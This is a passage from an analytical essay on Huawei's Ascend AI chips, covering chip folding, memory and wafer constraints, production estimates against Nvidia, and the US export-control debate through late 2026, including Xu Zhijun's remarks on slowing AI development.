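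Heat is the other difficulty. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip uses hundreds. The folded Kirin core used 41% less power, but it also covered less area, so its heat per square millimetre fell by only 5.6%. Huawei achieved even that small reduction by leaving the circuits that use the most power unfolded. This would be harder in an AI chip, where arithmetic units that use a lot of power take up much of the area.

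Critics have mostly disputed Huawei's claim to originality. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called LogicFolding very good technology that TSMC has had for ten years, according to 南风窗. Yang Xuezhi, a former Huawei engineer, called it good engineering but a common industry technique that does not deserve to be called a law. In TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, G. Dan Hutcheson wrote that Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging", and that cost and heat had held such ideas back for five decades.

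The critics are right about the "law", which is a set of targets rather than a regularity like Moore's law. He's paper projects that delays will shrink by a factor of about 1.3 a year in phones and up to 10 in AI. The first version based these factors on production experience, but the revision describes them as expectations. Huang's remark is less convincing about the product. Zhang Haijun, a former engineer at the chip-design software company Synopsys, agrees that the principle is old but says Huawei is the first to mass-produce a chip with its logic split in this way.

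Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California San Diego, is more favourable. Huawei says its chips will reach the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. In 虎嗅's *5年后实现等效1.4纳米？* (2026), Kahng says that such a near date suggests Huawei has at least one tested route to the goal. He adds that recent nodes have brought smaller improvements than earlier ones, so the gap to close is smaller. But he expects "equivalent to 1.4 nm" to mean success on selected benchmarks, probably not equal layout density, top speed, yield or cost, which is a weaker claim than Huawei's claim about density. He would find Huawei's claim more persuasive if the company defined the tests in advance.

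Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic made on a 1.6 nm process in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend.

### Wafers and yield

Until 2030, Huawei has to get more computing from flat chips made on older nodes. SMIC makes the current Ascend 950 on N+3, a 5 to 7 nm class process with about half the transistor density of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

Huawei has adapted its chip design to the factory by using smaller dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the flaw density in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. The smaller dies therefore yield about twice as much usable silicon per wafer, although each one does less.

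When Xu spoke in 2024 of building on "practically available" processes, most of Huawei's AI chips apparently used dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei got 2.9 million TSMC dies through another company, Sophgo, despite the export controls, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies.

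That stock is running out, but SMIC has been expanding. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. It concluded that wafers would no longer limit Ascend production, because Huawei would run out of memory first.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking memory chips beside the processor and connecting them with thousands of fine wires. South Korean companies make much of the HBM supply, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

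Chinese buyers had prepared by importing 13 million stacks of HBM, by SemiAnalysis's count, of which Samsung supplied 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected China's leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. SemiAnalysis predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips that year.

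Huawei seems to have avoided that outcome by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. Epoch AI believes that one of them, the 950PR, uses a slower type of memory, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. Slower memory suits the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does many calculations for each piece of data it fetches. Writing the answer takes much more memory traffic, so Huawei reserves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage and training. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR.

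### Production compared with Nvidia's

Estimates of Ascend chip volumes for 2025 agree closely. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The market researcher IDC counted 812,000 shipped in China, against about 2.2 million from Nvidia, according to figures on 华尔街见闻. Nvidia sold 4.5 million worldwide.

For 2026 Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips against 5.9 million from Nvidia. It reaches Huawei's total by adding up the available memory:

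| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are guesses based on distributors' revenue. Still, the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast, so the much higher total comes mainly from the 950PR and the remaining foreign memory.

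Nvidia's lead is much larger in computing power than in units. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much. Better links can help Huawei build a few very large systems, but they cannot close this gap, and those systems use up a large part of Huawei's supply. Xu's planned SuperCluster of more than 520,000 chips would need more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

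Customers also pay more for the same theoretical speed. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. The two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some work, such as generating answers.

In September 2026 Xu told reporters that how widely developers use Ascend for training would now depend on supply rather than demand. He blamed the shortage on a worldwide failure to prepare for the AI boom, and expected global supply to catch up with demand around 2029 and Chinese supply perhaps somewhat later. A global shortage is only part of the explanation, because Huawei, unlike foreign companies, cannot legally buy Korean HBM. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, but even its optimistic scenario for 2030 gives Huawei only 12% to 18% of the computing power that Epoch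 expects Nvidia to ship in 2028.

Xu also said Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, as far as Huawei could count. That would be a large change from IDC's figures for 2025, though it could reflect lower Nvidia sales as much as higher Huawei sales.

### The 2025 roadmap and what Huawei delivered

In September 2025 Xu announced dates and sizes for the next products. A year later, Huawei was ahead of schedule on chips but had made its SuperPoDs much smaller.

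| Product | Plan in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 chips, late 2026 | 1,024-chip machine shown in July 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 chips, late 2027 | Up to 4,096 chips, on sale from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960 chips | Late 2027 | 960DT in early 2027, 960PR in the third quarter |

The smaller sizes come from Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), which reports that the new machine raises the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. Huawei calls that machine the 960E, so a larger 960 may still follow.

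The reductions weaken Xu's comparison with Nvidia's NVL144. With 1,024 chips, the Atlas 950 has about 1 EFLOPS, slightly less than the NVL144's 1.2. Xu had claimed it would have 6.7 times as much as the NVL144. The 4,096-chip machine will reach about 8 EFLOPS, roughly what Xu had promised from the Atlas 950 a year earlier.

Experts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) attribute the smaller 960 to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. The difficulty of building the largest machines is at least as likely a cause, because a shortage limits the total number of chips, but Huawei could still group those it has into a few large SuperPoDs. In the design Epoch AI describes, 16 racks of 64 chips form a block of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight blocks into a machine of 8,192. The machine Huawei showed in July is the size of a single block.

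Huawei's progress with the older 910C is clearer. Wang said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C SuperPoDs. At 384 chips each, they would contain more than 384,000 chips, over half of the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Wang's speech and Xu's remarks both attribute these deployments to the 910C, though one report on 华尔街见闻 attributes them to the newer 950.

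Wang also said that 950 SuperPoDs were already in commercial use at scale, while Xu told reporters that those built on the 950DT were still in testing. Both statements can be true if Wang meant SuperPoDs with the 950PR, which Huawei released first and sells mainly for running trained models. Even so, "at scale" was somewhat exaggerated, since Xu said that not many 950PRs had reached the market. He expected 950DT SuperPoDs to be supplied in volume around the end of the year.

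TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business began selling access to 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in a southern Chinese coastal city in mid-November. It serves overseas customers, although Xu had said that Chinese customers would come first. The project cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, which would buy about 7,500 chips at $20,000 each if all of it were spent on chips.

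## How observers interpreted the remarks

Commentators took Xu's 2024 speech as an admission that American export controls were holding China back, as an announcement of a way around them, or as a sales pitch. These interpretations are compatible. Both sides of an American debate over selling chips to China soon cited Huawei's admissions.

### An admission that the controls work

The day after the speech, Hsiao reported in *Huawei acknowledges chip manufacturing limitations in pursuit of advanced computing solutions* that Xu had publicly recognised for the first time that China's limited chipmaking held Huawei back. It is doubtful that this was the first time, because Tom's Hardware's *Huawei says China's AI progress will not be stopped by US sanctions* reported that Huawei's Zhang Ping'an had already conceded in July that China faced limited computing power. Xu's addition was the forecast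 that the lag would last.

In November Gao and Wu reported that on at least one trial production line, engineers had to replace Chinese equipment with foreign machines to get reasonable output. In 2025 China Daily quoted Xu as saying that the sanctions kept Huawei from using TSMC, so a single Huawei chip still lagged behind Nvidia's.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, has made the most detailed case that the controls work. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, he calculated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He concluded that Huawei was "evidence that the controls are working". David Feith, a former US official, repeated the 17-fold figure in a statement published by the Hudson Institute. He added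 that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, three months after its release, lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

A lag doesn't prove that the controls caused it, since SMIC was behind TSMC before they began. McGuire makes a better argument in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview recorded soon after Xu's 2025 roadmap. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, its next chips compared much worse with Nvidia's. Huawei still knew how to design chips, so manufacturing is probably the reason. This is good evidence that losing TSMC hurt Huawei, but weaker evidence about the controls on chipmaking tools, because nobody knows how fast SMIC would have advanced with EUV machines.

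McGuire also points out that the Ascend 950 scores lower than the older 910C on the measure used in American export rules, and suggests that Chinese factories are struggling. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 12,500. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 8,000. But the 910C has no native support for the 8-bit FP8 format, so a developer who can use FP8 gets up to 28% more speed from the 950. The lower score therefore partly reflects a change in design, although Huawei's choice of smaller dies fits McGuire's suspicion about yields.

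### A way round the controls

Other early coverage was more hopeful. Geopolitechs put "Solving China's Computing Power Shortage" in its headline. Caixin Global presented the speech as a bid for self-reliance and quoted Xu's remark that the American restrictions brought "both challenges and opportunities".

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made the hopeful case in a June 2025 interview on the front page of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In the translation by Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, Ren says that the United States has exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's single chips are a generation behind. He says Huawei makes up for this by using "mathematics to compensate for physics" and clusters of chips to compensate for single chips. He also says there is no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering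 produce results that match the state of the art.

Schneider asks in a note how this fits with Ren's earlier modesty. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2025), replies that both statements can be true. She is right about a single system, since enough weak chips can match fewer strong ones. But Ren's reassurance doesn't extend to the country's total supply, because a chip used in one cluster can't be used in another. Xu was also gloomier than Ren. According to Sun, he told reporters three months later that Huawei was "one or two generations behind" and might fall further behind.

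Xu's 2025 roadmap drew bolder coverage. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Unveils AI Chip Roadmap to Challenge Nvidia’s Lead* (2025) described a multiyear plan to challenge Nvidia's dominance, and Sun wrote that Huawei was turning its weakness in single chips into a system-level advantage. Reactions to the Tau Scaling Law in May 2026 were more cautious. In Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026), the analyst Brady Wang expected China to narrow the gap in the short term but not to close it at the most advanced nodes. Mark Greeven, a management professor, argued in IMD's *Huawei’s innovation strategy as old rules stop working* (2026) that Huawei had chosen a different measure of performance because it could not compete on transistor size, and that it had not overcome the constraint.

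In answer to the optimists, McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he and his colleagues in government modelled China's computing power in 2024, they already assumed that China could combine chips without any loss. A working SuperPoD would not have changed their forecast, which depended on how many chips China could make. He estimates that Huawei will have made at most about 600 of the planned 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 racks. Counting machines exaggerates the difference, but even at Xu's ratio of 6.7 NVL144 racks to one SuperPoD, 600 SuperPoDs would equal only about 4,000 Nvidia racks.

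McGuire was too pessimistic about Huawei's production. He treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI and IDC have both since estimated about that number. His conclusion still holds, because even with 800,000 chips he put Huawei's computing output at only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, and his figure of 4% for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

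Some Chinese scientists object to relying on more chips. *多名院士专家谈人工智能* (2024), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, covers a meeting held about two months before Xu's speech. Chen Runsheng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued there that ever-larger models would exhaust energy supplies. The human brain runs on a few tens of watts, he said, so China should study how to store and process knowledge more efficiently. Qian Depei, another member, doubted that China could beat the United States by copying it with restricted hardware and less data.

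They were criticising the American approach to AI, not Huawei, but the objection applies equally to SuperPoDs. The brain is evidence that far more efficient intelligence is possible, but not of how soon engineers could build it, and companies need computers in the meantime. Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the same meeting, held a view closer to Xu's. He wanted China to use its two decades of supercomputing experience to build specialised supercomputers for large models.

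Chinese technology companies had practical doubts. Thorbecke wrote in June 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had spent billions stockpiling Nvidia chips, and that most large technology firms had yet to place major orders with Huawei, whose chips tended to overheat.

### A case for buying from Huawei

Tech Edition's *Huawei to accelerate AI development across industries despite US tech sanctions* treated the 2024 speech mainly as business news, describing the AI strategy as an effort to find new revenue and more corporate customers. Huawei's cloud business was the second largest in China, after Alibaba's, and its revenue had grown 21.9% in 2023 to 55.29 billion yuan. In Geopolitechs's translation, Xu openly calls the rush to train large models "undoubtedly a major benefit" to Huawei as a supplier of computing power.

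By 2025 the pitch had become more political. Forrester called that year's announcements "statements of strategic autonomy" for Huawei and its customers, but warned that companies operating in several regions might face regulatory trouble if they bought Huawei equipment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already warned companies worldwide in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. Schneider relays a report that one Chinese data-centre firm then halted even a small order.

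A few observers thought Huawei and Beijing were exaggerating their weakness. Tom's Hardware's *'Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation'* interpreted Ren's interview as a deliberate show of vulnerability during trade talks with Washington. Schneider suggested a motive: American officials who believe Chinese chipmaking is weak may think they concede little by relaxing controls on the tools and materials it needs.

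This may explain why the People's Daily put the interview on its front page, but it does not make the admission false. Xu had said much the same in September 2024, before those talks, and production figures have since supported his claim. The sales motive also matters less now that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand.

### The American argument over selling chips

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued for years that the controls strengthened Huawei. He called it one of the world's most formidable technology companies and said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. He also said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, though Schneider notes there is little data to confirm this. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026.

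ITIF (2025), an American think tank that favours looser limits on chip sales, made a similar argument without Huang's exaggeration. New restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, had cost the company $5.5 billion. ITIF argued that such losses leave American firms with less to spend on their next products, while Chinese buyers turn to domestic suppliers.

McGuire blames part of the disagreement on Washington's rules. Once the government began to allow sales of chips only slightly better than China's best, American companies could sell more by overstating how good Chinese chips were. He says fear of Huawei helped persuade the Trump administration to approve sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200. In the resulting debate, Nvidia praised Huawei, while Huawei's founder played down his own company.

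The two sides are often talking about different controls. Huang and ITIF are right that limits on Nvidia's sales help Huawei, and McGuire is right that limits on chipmaking tools and memory hurt it. Xu's admission was about manufacturing, so it supports the case for controlling tools but doesn't settle whether Washington should let Nvidia sell to China.

The effect of letting Nvidia sell chips to China depends partly on whether they would replace Huawei's or add to them. At present they would mostly add to them, because Huawei sells everything it can produce, so the sales would strengthen Chinese AI now. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The best argument for selling is that a steady supply of Nvidia chips would give Chinese developers less reason to start writing software for Huawei's, which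 might leave Chinese chips weaker later. Thorbecke expects that if DeepSeek or another leading company built its models on Huawei's chips, other developers would probably have to follow.

The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* rejects that trade. It argues that the controls were meant to prolong the American lead during a critical period, not to be completely effective forever. On this view, the policy will not have failed just because China eventually builds a strong chip industry. But the argument depends heavily on when that period ends.

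### The rules in late 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, send the chips for independent testing in the United States, and check who will use them, including remote users. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country for testing.

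Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad, but BIS restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments.

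Another part of the rule could affect Huawei more directly. It leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies through another company.

Within a year, Washington had opened one route to American chips and narrowed another. This supports Xu's complaint that Chinese companies cannot base their plans on American permission. The rental rule should also send more customers to Huawei, but it will not help Huawei make more chips.

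### Xu on calls to slow AI

At Huawei Connect in September 2026, a journalist asked Xu about recent calls by leading American AI developers to slow down. According to Huawei's summary of the session on LiveNews.co.nz, Xu said American developers have more computing power, so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, while Chinese models are mostly open and their progress is easier to see. He said concern about AI risks might be weaker in China, and that Chinese developers need to speed up to reach a level where they could feel those risks too. They might then agree with the Americans, he said. He added that the industry must balance development against managing risk, and must at least ensure that AI serves good ends.

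Xu was suggesting that developers start to worry when their own models become powerful enough, and that computing power affects how soon this happens. Chinese developers are short of computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. If Xu is right, then by delaying powerful Chinese models, the export controls may also delay the experience that would make Chinese developers willing to slow down.

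But there are simpler explanations. A company that is behind has a reason to oppose a slowdown whatever it thinks of the risks, because a pause could preserve its rivals' lead. Huawei also sells more computers if Chinese developers speed up. Xu's advice also doesn't follow from his explanation, since developers can learn about dangers from American test results without first building equally powerful models.

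Xu's answer is weak evidence about Chinese attitudes in general. He runs a hardware company, and he hedged his comparison with "might" and "maybe". He cited no survey, named no Chinese developer who shared his view, and did not speak for the government.

The next few years may provide a better test of Xu's explanation. Liao Heng said at the same session that six or seven Chinese laboratories would aim to train models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, up from about 5 trillion now. Xu's explanation will look more convincing if those laboratories become more worried as their models grow, even while still behind their American rivals. Otherwise, competition is the likelier reason for wanting to go faster.
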